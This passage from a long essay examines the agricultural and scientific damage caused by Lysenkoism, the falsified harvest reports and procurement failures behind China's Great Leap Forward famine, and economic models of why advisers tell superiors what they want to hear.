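National yields also leave out some of the most obvious losses from Lysenko's methods, because they measure the harvest without subtracting the seed sown. In 1940 farms reported sowing 14 million hectares with vernalized seed. If they used an extra 100 kg per hectare, as Burda's claim of doubled seed implies, they sowed an additional 1.4 million tonnes of grain. At Konstantinov's figure of 4 kg per hectare, this increased the harvest by only about 56,000 tonnes.

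The net loss would be about 1.3 million tonnes, or a little over 1% of that year's harvest. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the 14 million hectares may have existed only in reports and not every farm would have doubled its seed. It leaves out the cost of the extra labour.

Young repeats an estimate by Lewontin and Levins that one billion roubles were wasted on the oaks that Lysenko had foresters plant in clusters. This is the most specific sum anyone has attached to one of Lysenko's methods, but Young does not explain how Lewontin and Levins arrived at it. Estimating how much of the planting cost was a loss caused by Lysenko would also require knowing how many trees would have survived on the steppe if planted in the ordinary way.

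Lyubishchev was unusually qualified to make a broader estimate because he had already criticized most studies of how well pest control worked. His wife recalls in his collected letters and articles that he thought he knew farming and field trials better than other biologists, and so should examine Lysenko's practical achievements himself. He thought other critics were trying to patch up a building that had already collapsed. He finished a first version of his critique in July 1953, titled "The Arakcheev Regime in Biology" after a tsarist minister notorious for brutal discipline, and sent Khrushchev a revised version in October.

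He asked whether the trials were sound and whether the gains were worth their cost. This works well for judging a single method, but a trustworthy national total would require records from treated and untreated fields, which farms mostly did not keep. The 1955 Letter of Three Hundred had the same problem. Aleksandrov, one of its three writers, later called the damage to farming incalculable and described practices that made it so. The authorities imposed each method on huge areas at once, without proper trials or attention to local conditions, and Lysenko's side falsified data to hide failures.

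Aleksandrov's list of harmful methods also includes some that were not originally Lysenko's, such as a rotation of crops and grasses devised by the soil scientist Vasilii Williams. Any estimate of the damage Lysenko caused therefore depends on whether it counts everything his side promoted or only the methods he invented.

### Hybrid maize

Hybrid maize is the best-known example of a good method that Soviet farms adopted too late. Maize plants normally pollinate one another. To make hybrid seed, breeders force plants to pollinate themselves for several generations, which produces weak but uniform lines. They then cross lines that are not closely related. The offspring are much more vigorous than their parents and usually yield more than ordinary maize. The advantage shrinks in the next generation, so farmers need new seed every year.

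Lysenko condemned the method used to breed hybrid maize because it began with inbreeding, which he considered harmful. He preferred to cross whole varieties, which usually increases yields less. Hardly any American farmers grew hybrid maize in 1930, but nearly all did by the mid-1950s. Soviet farms began planting it on a large scale only after 1955, when Khrushchev became enthusiastic about maize and the government bought seed from Iowa.

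Around 1950, Soviet farms grew about 5 million hectares of maize for grain and harvested about 1.4 tonnes per hectare, or 7 million tonnes a year. If hybrids had raised yields by 15%, a cautious figure based on American experience, farms would have harvested about 1 million more tonnes a year. Over 15 years, the loss comes to roughly 15 million tonnes, or perhaps half that if farms had switched gradually, as American ones did.

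A million tonnes of grain could have fed several million people for a year, but it was little more than 1% of a Soviet grain harvest of about 80 million tonnes. A loss of that size would have been indistinguishable from the ordinary effects of weather. The extra seed used for vernalization was a loss of the same order, and national wheat yields would not include it at all.

Even this estimate assumes that Soviet farms could have used hybrids well. They would have needed a seed industry to deliver fresh seed each spring, and German troops occupied much of the best maize land during the war. Khrushchev also adopted hybrid maize while he was still supporting Lysenko, so official doctrine did not prevent its use once the leader wanted it. Lysenko's opposition clearly delayed the adoption of hybrids, but nobody knows by how many years.

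The doctrine did not block every improvement. The Soviet breeder Lukianenko had begun his work on wheat before Norman Borlaug started breeding similar wheats in Mexico. Borlaug's wheats led to the rapid rise in harvests known as the Green Revolution. The largest loss to Soviet farming may still have come from good methods that were not adopted, because a better variety raises harvests every year on every farm that sows it. This loss is also the hardest to estimate, since it depends on discoveries that Soviet breeders never had the chance to make.

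### Posts, textbooks and a missing generation

The evidence of harm is much stronger for science than for farming, because the state banned genetics by name, on known dates, and dismissed people for teaching it. Historians do not have to separate the effects of these orders from those of the weather.

Besides the 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948, Borinskaya and colleagues count more than 26 people who lost their jobs at Vavilov's plant institute after his arrest. Including the leading researchers there who died or spent years in prison or exile brings the institute's total to at least 48. For comparison, they cite a count of 41 biologists persecuted in Nazi Germany, 2 murdered and 39 dismissed. The Soviet list is incomplete, but it also includes people whom the police might have arrested even without Lysenko.

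Sources differ on how long students went without genetics. Young writes that no genetics textbooks appeared between 1938 and the early 1960s, while Borinskaya and colleagues say that universities taught the subject until 1948 and that the next textbook came out in 1963. Both could be right if teachers used older books. Young, who met several former biologists in Moscow in 1971, also heard about a student who failed exams for being unable to memorize Lysenko's doctrine. The censorship had gaps. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA appeared in an obscure Soviet volume on nucleotide chemistry, which sold out at once.

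Leningrad students could hear lectures on genetics again from 1955, but most others had to wait until about 1965, a gap of roughly 17 years. If biologists work for 40 years and the same number graduate each year, people trained during the gap made up 17/40, or more than 40%, of working biologists in 1965, and the last of them would retire in about 2005. Some taught themselves genetics later, but many had also learned poor experimental habits. Aleksandrov writes that most of Lysenko's followers had no notion of strict controls, sufficient repetition or statistical reliability, and that Lysenko told them they had to believe in a result to obtain it.

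There seems to be no good study of publications or citations that measures the loss. A useful study would compare the change in the Soviet share of the world's genetics papers after 1948 with the change in a field that wasn't banned, such as chemistry. For example, if the share fell by eight percentage points in genetics and two in chemistry, the ban might account for the remaining six points. A simple count of Soviet biology papers would be misleading because Lysenkoism also generated many publications. According to Aleksandrov, by 1952 Lysenko had published more than 200 newspaper articles, and others had published more than 250 works about him.

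Without such a study, the best evidence of how long the delay lasted is the judgment of geneticists. Levins and Lewontin, who found no harm to wheat yields, wrote that Lysenko's movement had interrupted pioneering Soviet research in genetics and "set it back a generation". As Marxists who thought their philosophy helped biologists, they had no reason to exaggerate the damage. The British biologist John Maynard Smith, who quoted them when reviewing *The Dialectical Biologist* in the London Review of Books, thought Russian biology had still not recovered after thirty years. A delay of a generation fits the gap in teaching. Maynard Smith's longer estimate is harder to attribute to Lysenko alone, because Soviet biologists of the 1970s and 1980s also lacked modern equipment and could seldom travel to foreign laboratories.

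## Inflated harvest reports in China's Great Leap Forward

In China, false harvest reports contributed to the deadliest famine in history. The Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong began in 1958, was a campaign to industrialize the country and multiply its harvests within a few years. Some of its farming methods came from Lysenko's teaching, but much of the damage came from officials who exaggerated their harvests and a government that collected grain based on those reports.

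### Targets and "sputniks"

In November 1957 Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. Over the following months he attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, for wanting to go more slowly, and both confessed their mistakes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, rose to the Politburo, while Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post.

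Local officials had already been warned by the Anti-rightist Campaign of 1957–58, in which the party branded nearly half a million people as enemies. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that criticizing the way the state collected grain was one of the main grounds for the charge.

The central government then gave most counties a grain yield target that was based on their location and far too high. Under the first Five-Year Plan, factories had often met their quotas with shoddy goods, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Farm officials could meet theirs more easily by reporting grain that didn't exist.

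On 8 June 1958 the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, reported a record wheat yield at the Satellite Commune in Henan, the province that had just lost its cautious leader. The headline compared the harvest to a satellite, after the Soviet Sputnik of the previous October, and officials everywhere began to "launch sputniks". The table gives some of the claims that Fan and colleagues list, and two from newspaper headlines cited in *Satellite as method* (Cao, 2025). A jin is 500 g, and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare.

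| Date in 1958 | Province | Crop | Jin per mu | Tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Henan | Wheat | 2,105 | 16 |
| 12 June | Henan | Wheat | 3,530 | 26 |
| 18 June | Hubei | Wheat | 4,353 | 33 |
| 30 June | Hebei | Wheat | 5,103 | 38 |
| 12 July | Fujian | Rice | 3,275 | 25 |
| 5 September | Guangdong | Rice | 60,437 | 453 |
| 22 September | Qinghai | Wheat | 8,585 | 64 |

The first claimed yield was about ten times the Chinese average for grain and close to today's world record for wheat. It was also slightly more than Lysenko had promised Stalin from branching wheat. The rice harvest claimed in September would have covered the whole field with grain about 8 cm deep.

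Some officials invented their figures. Others had peasants dig up nearly ripe plants from several fields and pack them into one, which inspectors and photographers could visit. The fields were small. The first record came from five mu (a third of a hectare), so the crop from about ten ordinary fields of that size would have been enough to stage it. A famous photograph appeared to show children standing on wheat dense enough to hold their weight. According to an account from San José State University, someone interviewed by the journalist Jasper Becker said the children were standing on a hidden bench.

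*People's Daily* published hundreds of articles celebrating the records, so each claim became the figure other places had to beat. Xu and Tian (2020), in *Is Lying Contagious?*, used newspaper archives to trace when each county first made such a claim. Exaggeration spread mainly between counties that were close both geographically and politically, as one would expect if officials were watching the rivals their superiors compared them with. But newspapers printed only the claims their editors chose, so the study is better evidence of how publicity spread than of who lied first.

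### Close planting and deep ploughing

In 1958 Mao summed up his farm policy under eight headings: soil, fertilizer, water, seed, close planting, plant protection, tools and field management. Most of this was ordinary agronomy. Close planting and deep ploughing, which came under "soil", did harm because officials carried them to extremes.

Close planting means sowing more seed on the same land. This can raise the yield of a thinly sown field, but beyond a certain density the plants compete for light, water and nutrients. They grow thin, fall over easily and set little grain. A crowded field looks impressive just after the seed sprouts, but the plants start to struggle when they have to draw their nutrients from the soil. The method also wastes seed. Sowing wheat at ten times the usual 100 kg per hectare uses a tonne of grain per hectare, and an average hectare yielded only about 1.6 tonnes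 in 1958.

The argument for close planting came from Lysenko. Fourie, in *What was the Great Leap Forward?*, describes the belief that seeds of the same type would not compete with each other, the theory behind Lysenko's clusters of oaks. Becker traces close planting to Lysenko, and Cao writes that China adopted these techniques as part of learning from the Soviet Union. But the extreme densities were probably a Chinese addition, since Lysenko had recommended wide rows for millet, and counties competing for record harvests had their own reasons to sow more thickly.

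Deep ploughing has a weaker connection with Lysenko. Its supporters thought plants would grow stronger roots in deeply loosened soil. The closest Soviet model was the method of Terentii Maltsev, a farmer in western Siberia whom Lysenko praised, but Maltsev loosened the soil to about half a metre and did not turn it over. Fourie writes that farmers in China planted seed up to 2 metres deep, but this figure must refer to the ploughing, since a wheat seedling cannot reach the surface from much more than 10 cm down.

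Digging this deep could bury fertile topsoil under poorer soil, and it took a great deal of labour. A hectare dug to 1 metre contains 10,000 cubic metres of earth, which would take one person 2,000 days to dig at 5 cubic metres a day. Meanwhile, 41 million farm workers, about a fifth of the total, left the fields between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel.

Chinese scientists were in a poor position to object, because the Anti-rightist Campaign had singled out intellectuals. Some joined in, and Cao cites a 1993 memoir by Xue Pan'gao about competing with peasants to launch sputniks. In 1958 the journal *Insect World* praised peasants for mixing their own insecticides and declared that Chinese research on insects had "cast off the foreign formulas". Ho (2026), in *A Revolution Across Art and Science*, quotes the article as an example of the campaign's "mass science", in which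 workers and peasants were supposed to contribute practical knowledge. The book argues that historians should take these experiments seriously, including work on biogas and weather forecasting, without denying the famine. This is fair for biogas, but close planting was mass science only in name, because many peasants knew how thickly to sow their own fields and had to follow orders instead.

The best-known scientific contribution came from Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who had returned from the California Institute of Technology in 1955. On 16 June 1958, eight days after the first "sputnik" harvest report, he published an article in *China Youth Daily* on how much grain a mu of land could produce. By the usual account, Qian assumed that plants could use 30% of the sunlight falling on a field, and that a fifth of what they made with it would be edible grain. He concluded that yields could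 be more than twenty times 2,000 jin per mu, or over 40,000 jin.

Qian's arithmetic is roughly right, but the assumption that crops can store 30% of the sunlight they receive is wrong. A square metre of farmland receives about 5 billion joules of sunlight a year, and a kilogram of grain contains about 15 million joules. If crops stored 30% of that sunlight and a fifth of the stored energy went into grain, each square metre would produce 20 kg. This is 200 tonnes per hectare, or about 27,000 jin per mu, the same order of magnitude as Qian's result. But crops usually store only about 1% of the year's sunlight, and even in theory wheat and rice cannot store much more than 5%. At 1%, the same calculation gives less than 7 tonnes per hectare.

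Qian wrote about what might be possible and did not confirm that anyone had achieved it. But readers could easily take a famous scientist's calculation as support for the reports. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, later recalled that Mao cited the article as a reason he had believed the reports.

### From the reports to the grain collection

The state had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. From 1955 to 1957 it estimated a normal yield for each piece of land from past harvests and fixed the amount it would take for three years. In 1958 it began to base procurement on the expected output of the coming harvest. Under the old rule, an official's exaggerated harvest claim would not have affected the amount due until the next revision, but now it could increase the amount the state took that year.

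Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes of grain but reports 150, and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. The state takes 45 tonnes and leaves 55, whereas an honest report would have left 70. The farmers keep over a fifth less grain than they would have, although the official rate is unchanged. If 70 tonnes would have fed them for a year, 55 tonnes will last about nine and a half months at the same rate of eating.

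If the report exceeds the true harvest by a fraction *i* and the state takes a share *p* of the reported harvest, the farmers keep a fraction 1 − *p*(1 + *i*) of what they grew. The table assumes a true harvest of 100 and a state share of 30%.

| Reported harvest | State takes | Farmers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 150 | 45 | 55 |
| 188 (the national exaggeration in 1958) | 56 | 44 |
| 408 (Shandong's exaggeration in 1958) | 122 | Less than nothing |

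Among the 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures, Shandong exaggerated its 1958 harvest the most, by 308%, and Jilin the least, by 13%. Sichuan reported double its true harvest. A province like Shandong could not have delivered the amount it owed based on its reported harvest, so the state must have collected less than its own rule implied.

The actual rule could be harsher than a flat 30%. He and Wu cite an instruction to collect 80–90% of any surplus. If the state takes 30 tonnes of the first 100 and 80% of the imaginary extra 50, it takes 70 and leaves 30.

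National figures show the effect. Between 1957 and 1959, the amount the state took rose by 40% while output fell by 13%, so its share of the harvest rose by about 60%. When farms could not deliver, officials accused peasants of hiding grain, searched their homes and withheld their rations. Officials could treat the missing grain as proof of a crime instead of correcting the harvest report, much as Lysenko had blamed saboteurs.

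The leaders knew that local officials exaggerated, but they allowed far too little for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, told Mao that the harvest would be 425 million tonnes after a deduction for false reporting, and 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million tonnes. The table combines the rates of national exaggeration that He and Wu cite with the corrected output that Fan and colleagues use.

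| Year | Claimed harvest, million tonnes | Corrected harvest, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 375 | 200 |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 |
| 1960 | None published | About 144 |

Foreign specialists also had trouble estimating the harvests. Jones and Poleman (1962) recognized that the claims for 1958 and 1959 were inflated, but overestimated 1960 output by more than a quarter, thinking it had been close to the 1957 level of 185 million tonnes.

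The government based other decisions on the imaginary grain. Mao worried about how to store the surplus and proposed sowing less land. The area under grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959. China also exported a total of nearly 7 million tonnes of grain in 1959 and 1960. A household that does heavy farm work and includes children and old people needs an average of about 190 kg of grain per person a year, so these exports could have fed some 36 million people for a year. The state held another 16.5 million tonnes in its granaries in 1960.

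### The Lushan meeting

The party began to correct itself in the spring of 1959. On 29 April Mao wrote to farm officials, down to the leaders of village production teams, telling them to report what they could really harvest and to ignore impossible targets from above. He also told them to plant neither too thinly nor too thickly.

In July and August the leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter that criticized the pace of the campaign and the false reports of high yields but did not mention a famine. Mao treated it as an attack on his leadership, dismissed Peng and launched a national campaign against "right opportunists". In August the government cut its published figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million, which partly confirmed Peng's criticism.

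Officials drew the obvious conclusion. They reported another high harvest that autumn, although output had fallen by 15%, and procurement rose. Fan and colleagues estimate the number of deaths above the normal rate in each year:

| Year | Excess deaths, millions |
|---|---|
| 1958 | About 1 |
| 1959 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 10.1 |
| 1961 | 2.1 |

By this count, about 70% of the deaths came in 1960 and 1961, after the meeting. Some of these deaths would have happened anyway, since the government had already cut the area sown that year. But an honest count in November of the 1959 harvest could have reduced procurement before village stores ran out in early 1960.

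Information that could have corrected the error was available throughout. Xue Muqiao, the head of the National Bureau of Statistics, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing later asked for them. A few officials reported grain shortages in 1959. The central government told them to find solutions themselves, and some months later the officials reported that everything was under control.

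In October 1960, Mao learned of the disaster in Xinyang, a district of Henan where at least a million people had died. The deaths had begun about a year earlier. He then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province early in 1961 and found false reports and famine. That year the government cut procurement, sent grain to the villages and imported 5.8 million tonnes. Deaths fell by about four-fifths in 1961, although villages had less grain per head left from their own harvests than at any time since 1958.

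### Did the leaders know?

Fan and colleagues argue that provincial officials knew about the famine but the central government did not until late 1960. They tested this with provincial data for 1954–66, using the fact that the two levels of government controlled different flows of grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages.

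Before the Leap, Beijing took less grain from provinces that had bad harvests. After the floods of 1954, it reduced procurement in Hubei from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain to the province. In 1959 and 1960 it did not take less from provinces where the famine was worse, and it began to do so only in 1961. Provincial officials were already selling more grain back to the worst-hit areas in 1959. Fan and colleagues infer that these officials knew where the famine was worst at a time when Beijing did not.

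The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the inference assumes that Mao would have acted if he had known, which is the point in dispute. Fan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that peasants were the party's main supporters and that Mao did eventually reverse the policy. Officials may also have sold more grain back simply because the state had taken too much from the same villages a few months earlier. Cao adds that the political elite was not entirely unaware of the exaggeration, since Peng had raised it at Lushan. Most plausibly, the leaders knew the reports were exaggerated but not by how much, and had made it dangerous for anyone to tell them.

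### Ambition and fear among officials

In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) examined why some provinces took so much more grain than others. They compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by lower-ranking alternate members. An alternate could gain a great deal of status and privilege by promotion, while a full member had little chance of rising further, into the Politburo. Kung and Chen found that under alternates, the excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher and the death rate about 1.1 per thousand higher. They calculated that political rank alone explained 16.8% of the excess death rate.

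Researchers often cite this result, but it is no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Leaders who only just became full members should resemble those who only just missed. Near the cut-off, the difference in procurement was three times as large as the average difference between the two ranks. The design is stronger, but China had only about two dozen provinces, so very few leaders can have been near the cut-off.

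He and Wu studied fear instead of ambition, and had far more cases. They used local histories to count the people purged in the Anti-rightist Campaign in about 1,400 counties, and compared how procurement and death rates changed after 1957. An increase from 55 victims (the 25th percentile) to 226 (the 75th) raised the chance that the state left villages with less than a subsistence ration by 11 percentage points, and raised the death rate in a famine year from about 26 to 28 per thousand. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to exaggerate their harvests, and exaggerated them by more. To check whether some counties were simply more violent, He and Wu also used data on two earlier campaigns of repression unrelated to grain policy.

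The effect on deaths is modest, and counties with many victims may have differed in other ways. Local histories also tend to under-report state violence. Still, the study suggests that the purge caused its harm before any official had to decide whether to report a false harvest.

Targets may have mattered more. Liu and Zhou's *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (2017) compared counties on either side of the geographical lines that separated higher yield targets from lower ones. Raising the target by one standard deviation increased the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand, a very large effect given that the average county in He and Wu's data had 28 deaths per thousand that year.

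Gooch (2018), in *Resistance is Futile?*, concluded that the state's capacity to enforce its policies was also an important determinant of deaths. She used rugged terrain and the politics of provincial leaders to identify places where local officials could more easily avoid carrying out the plan.

### Why productive regions starved

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, but only in the famine years. One would expect the opposite in most famines, with the poorest farmland suffering most.

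They first asked whether the villages had enough food in total. After procurement, the 1959 harvest left the rural population with about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed about 800 to stay alive, and about 1,900 for adults to do heavy work and children to grow up healthy. The 2,300 figure includes grain that farms needed for seed and fodder, but even a quarter less would have been more than double what people needed to survive. The deaths must therefore have depended on how unevenly the grain was distributed.

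Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest failed. Suppose that officials want to leave every farmer 190 kg of grain, and that every harvest then comes in 20% below expectations:

| Kilograms per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 220 |
| Quota set in advance | 110 | 30 |
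| Actual harvest | 240 | 176 |
| Left after procurement | 130 | 146 |

The productive region ended up with less grain despite growing more, because the same percentage loss meant losing more kilograms, and the quota stayed the same.

Meng and colleagues tested this with data from 19 provinces. They estimated each harvest from weather, soil and similar data that officials had no reason to falsify, and estimated the quota from earlier harvests and their growth. Death rates were higher where the gap between expected and actual harvests was larger. As a further check, they used the 1990 census, in which few survivors born in a given year suggests many deaths or few births. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born during the famine. The researchers concluded that this procurement system explained 32–43% of the deaths.

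The main sample leaves out Sichuan and Guizhou, two of the provinces with the highest death rates, though Meng and colleagues report the same results with every province included. Fan and colleagues object, more seriously, that the system was not inherently rigid, because procurement did respond to bad harvests in 1954 and 1956. They note that it stopped responding in exactly the two years when Beijing had false information.

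The two explanations are more compatible than this dispute suggests. In Meng and colleagues' account, quotas set in advance would have killed people after a sudden crop failure even if every official had been honest. False reports raised the expected harvest further above the actual one and made officials in Beijing slower to see a reason to change the quotas.

### How much of the death toll came from each cause

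Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. Many scholars use a figure of about 30 million. The range is wide because local records were incomplete and because researchers disagree about how many people would have died in normal years. The party has also been reluctant to acknowledge the extent of the famine publicly, according to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014).

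If Meng and colleagues' share of 32–43% applies to the whole country, inflexible procurement killed 5–7 million people by the lowest estimate of total deaths and 14–19 million by the highest. Hiroyuki Kasahara and Bingjing Li, cited by He and Wu, estimate that there would have been 27% fewer excess deaths in 1960 if the state had kept its 1957 procurement policy. These percentages overlap because each describes part of the same over-collection, so they cannot be added together or to Kung and Chen's 16.8%.

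Other causes reduced the harvest itself. In *China's Great Leap*, An, Li and Yang (2001) blamed the collapse in output on a systemic failure of central planning. Li and Yang later found that the state had moved too much labour out of farming and taken so much grain that farmers were too weak to work, and that bad weather also contributed. Other economists point to the loss of rewards for individual effort in the communes, waste in communal kitchens that at first let people eat as much as they liked, and the priority given to feeding the cities.

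No study estimates how many deaths close planting and deep ploughing caused, but national figures give a rough limit on how much these methods reduced yields in 1959. Output fell by 15% that year while the area under grain fell by 9%, so the average yield per hectare fell by only about 6%. That 6% includes the effects of bad methods, missing workers, weak incentives and weather. Yields on land still being farmed probably fell somewhat more, since farmers would have abandoned their worst land first. Ruined fields could also have caused starvation in particular villages. Output fell by another 15% or so in 1960, but by then many farmers were starving and had eaten their seed.

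## Models of advisers who tell a sponsor what it wants to hear

Fear explains much of why Chinese officials reported grain that did not exist in 1958 and why Soviet biologists praised Lysenko in 1948. The officials had watched the party purge their colleagues, and many of the biologists remembered the arrests of the 1930s. But economists have shown that advisers can have reason to report what a superior already believes even in an ordinary firm, where the worst outcome is a smaller bonus. If the economists are right, false reports could continue after the terror ended.

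### Pay for agreeing with the boss

Canice Prendergast's classic *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) deals with subjective evaluation, in which a superior can judge a subordinate's work only by personal opinion. *Why Yes Men*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic set-up. A boss needs to know some number, such as the best value for a design setting. An employee can estimate it, and does so more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate, and nobody will ever learn the true number. To encourage effort, the boss pays more when the employee's estimate is close to the boss's own, because there is nothing else to check it against.

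Judging employees by how close their estimates come to the boss's works fairly well if they don't know what the boss thinks, because their best way to match the boss's estimate is then to aim for the truth. It works less well once they learn something about the boss's opinion.

Suppose that an agronomist has to estimate how much a seed treatment adds to the yield of a hectare. The agronomist's own trial shows no gain, with a standard error of 20 kg. The minister has a private estimate with a standard error of 40 kg. The agronomist hears a rumour that the minister's figure is 80 kg, and the rumour itself has a standard error of 20 kg. If these errors are independent, the agronomist should weight each piece of evidence by the inverse of its squared error:

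| What the agronomist is estimating | Weight on the trial (0 kg) | Weight on the rumour (80 kg) | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real gain | 5/6 | 1/6 | 13 kg |
| The minister's opinion of the gain | 1/6 | 5/6 | 67 kg |

An agronomist whose bonus depends on agreeing with the minister will report 67 kg. The minister, who doesn't know about the rumour, will take this as independent confirmation.

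A flat salary would remove the reason to slant the report, but also the reason to run the trial carefully. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. The desire to conform causes waste even among workers who don't mind taking risks, and it makes firms likely to centralize their decisions.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can produce both effort and honest reporting. In the example above, the minister could use a simple scheme of this kind by asking for both the trial result and the rumour, calculating the prediction that follows from them, and paying according to how close it came. The agronomist would then gain nothing by misstating the trial. Conformity therefore isn't inevitable, but this solution needs a superior who wants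 the truth and a subordinate willing to admit to having heard gossip about the superior's views.

The blog essay objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide any opinion until the report comes in, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that they may want to show dominance, or may have bosses of their own who will think badly of a manager whose staff disagree. The second explanation fits China in 1958, where counties answered to provinces and provinces to Beijing. Soviet leaders, however, sometimes left their opinions unclear, as Stalin did before Yuri Zhdanov's lecture of April 1948.

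Competition between subordinates can worsen this problem by leading them to agree too much with preconceived ideas. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled this as a tournament in which employees gather private information for an investment decision and the best performer wins a prize. In their model, paying each employee under an individual contract reduces this tendency, but the Chinese party did not offer that option to officials competing for promotion.

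### A confident sponsor and a weak test

In Prendergast's model, nobody ever learns the truth. But an adviser may still conform when the truth always becomes known, even if the adviser doesn't want to please anyone. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

A sponsor and an adviser both think there is a 0.9 probability that a system is safe. The adviser runs a test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and the result is "unsafe". Either the system is safe and the test is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the system is unsafe and the test is right, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Given this result, the probability that the system is safe is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. An adviser who earns a bonus only if the verdict proves correct should therefore report "safe".

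The adviser reports "safe" whichever result the test gives, so the report carries no information. The sponsor still believes that the risk is 10 per cent, although the test result has raised it to 31 per cent. If the sponsor would have stopped at a risk of 20 per cent, not knowing the result changes its decision. This happens even though nobody has threatened the adviser and the verdict "safe" is more likely to be right than wrong.

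With this kind of bonus, a single test can change the adviser's report only if the test's accuracy exceeds the strength of the prior belief, which here is 90 per cent. Even with a less accurate test, a second, independent "unsafe" result would bring the chance of safety down to 36 per cent, and the adviser would then report "unsafe".

The sponsor could also solve the problem by asking for the probability of safety instead of a verdict. It would then fine the adviser the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting safe as 1 and unsafe as 0. If the probability of safety is 0.69 after one "unsafe" result, an adviser who said 0.69 would lose 0.21 on average, and one who said 1 would lose 0.31.

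Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested a similar problem in a laboratory at Bocconi University. Participants worked with balls that had a coloured shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. The balls came from either an informative urn, where shell and core always matched, or an uninformative urn, where the shell's colour gave no clue to the core's. A reporter saw the shell of one ball, without knowing which urn it came from, and sent a message about its colour. An evaluator saw the message and the core, then judged how likely it was that the urn was informative. The higher this judgment, the more the reporter earned.

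Reporters had to tell the truth about a blue shell but could lie about an orange one. In one treatment, six cores in ten were blue, and an orange shell meant a 2/3 chance of an orange core, so reporting it honestly could be the better choice. In the other, eight in ten were blue, and an orange shell meant only a 3/7 chance of an orange core, so a reporter who expected the evaluator to trust the message did better by saying "blue".

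As the theory predicts, reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain. But lying was widespread in both treatments, including the one where honesty could have benefited them. The evaluators had trouble learning how the reporters behaved. They put more weight on whether a message proved accurate in the treatment where more reporters lied. Reporters learned to be honest in the six-in-ten treatment when they faced a computer that took every message at face value.

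In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani says that firms can trust expert advice more when the outcome is very uncertain, and that advice is less valuable and less trustworthy when they already have good information. By the same logic, a sponsor who is nearly sure of the answer will learn least from asking, even if the sponsor is wrong.

### How often the truth has to come out

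Punishment adds a second reason to conform. Suppose now that the adviser knows that the system is unsafe. If the adviser says so, the truth comes out with probability *v* and honesty earns a reward *R*. Otherwise the adviser pays a cost *c* for dissenting. Silence earns nothing and costs nothing. Honesty then pays on average only if *vR* is greater than (1 − *v*)*c*, which means that *v* must exceed *c*/(*R* + *c*). This too is only an illustration, but it shows how fast the required chance of verification rises with the punishment. With *R* set at 10:

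| Cost of dissent, *c* | Chance of verification needed, *v* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% (one sixth) |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 90% |
| 990 | 99% |

Mild penalties for unwelcome advice do little harm if someone checks the facts even occasionally, but severe ones can silence even advisers who are almost certain that the truth will come out. For the physicists on the Soviet bomb project, the probability that the truth would come out (*v*) was close to 1, because nobody could hide a failed explosion.

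Uncertainty raises the threshold further. The adviser with a single "unsafe" result has only a 31 per cent chance of being right. If the adviser is rewarded only when a check confirms the warning, and loses 2 for dissenting in every other case, the sponsor has to check more than 54 per cent of the time rather than 17 per cent. Early warnings need the most protection because they are usually uncertain.

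The formula treats *v* as fixed, but a political sponsor can often choose it. Lysenko's farm, for example, was not inspected until Khrushchev lost power. Delay also matters, because a reward that comes 16 years later is worth much less to someone who has lost a job today, and Nikolai Vavilov's came only after his death.

Experiments give some support to the idea that checking keeps advisers honest. According to *Looking into Crystal Balls*, reporters have a strong incentive to be truthful when their reputation depends heavily on whether their statements prove accurate. In another set of laboratory experiments, *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers who could gain by misleading the people they advised showed little self-serving bias when they built up reputations that those people used. The two findings are compatible, because a record of honest dealing restrains an adviser who is tempted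 to cheat for money, while a reputation for being well informed can tempt an adviser to hide an unlikely finding. Neither study exposed advisers to a risk comparable to losing their careers.
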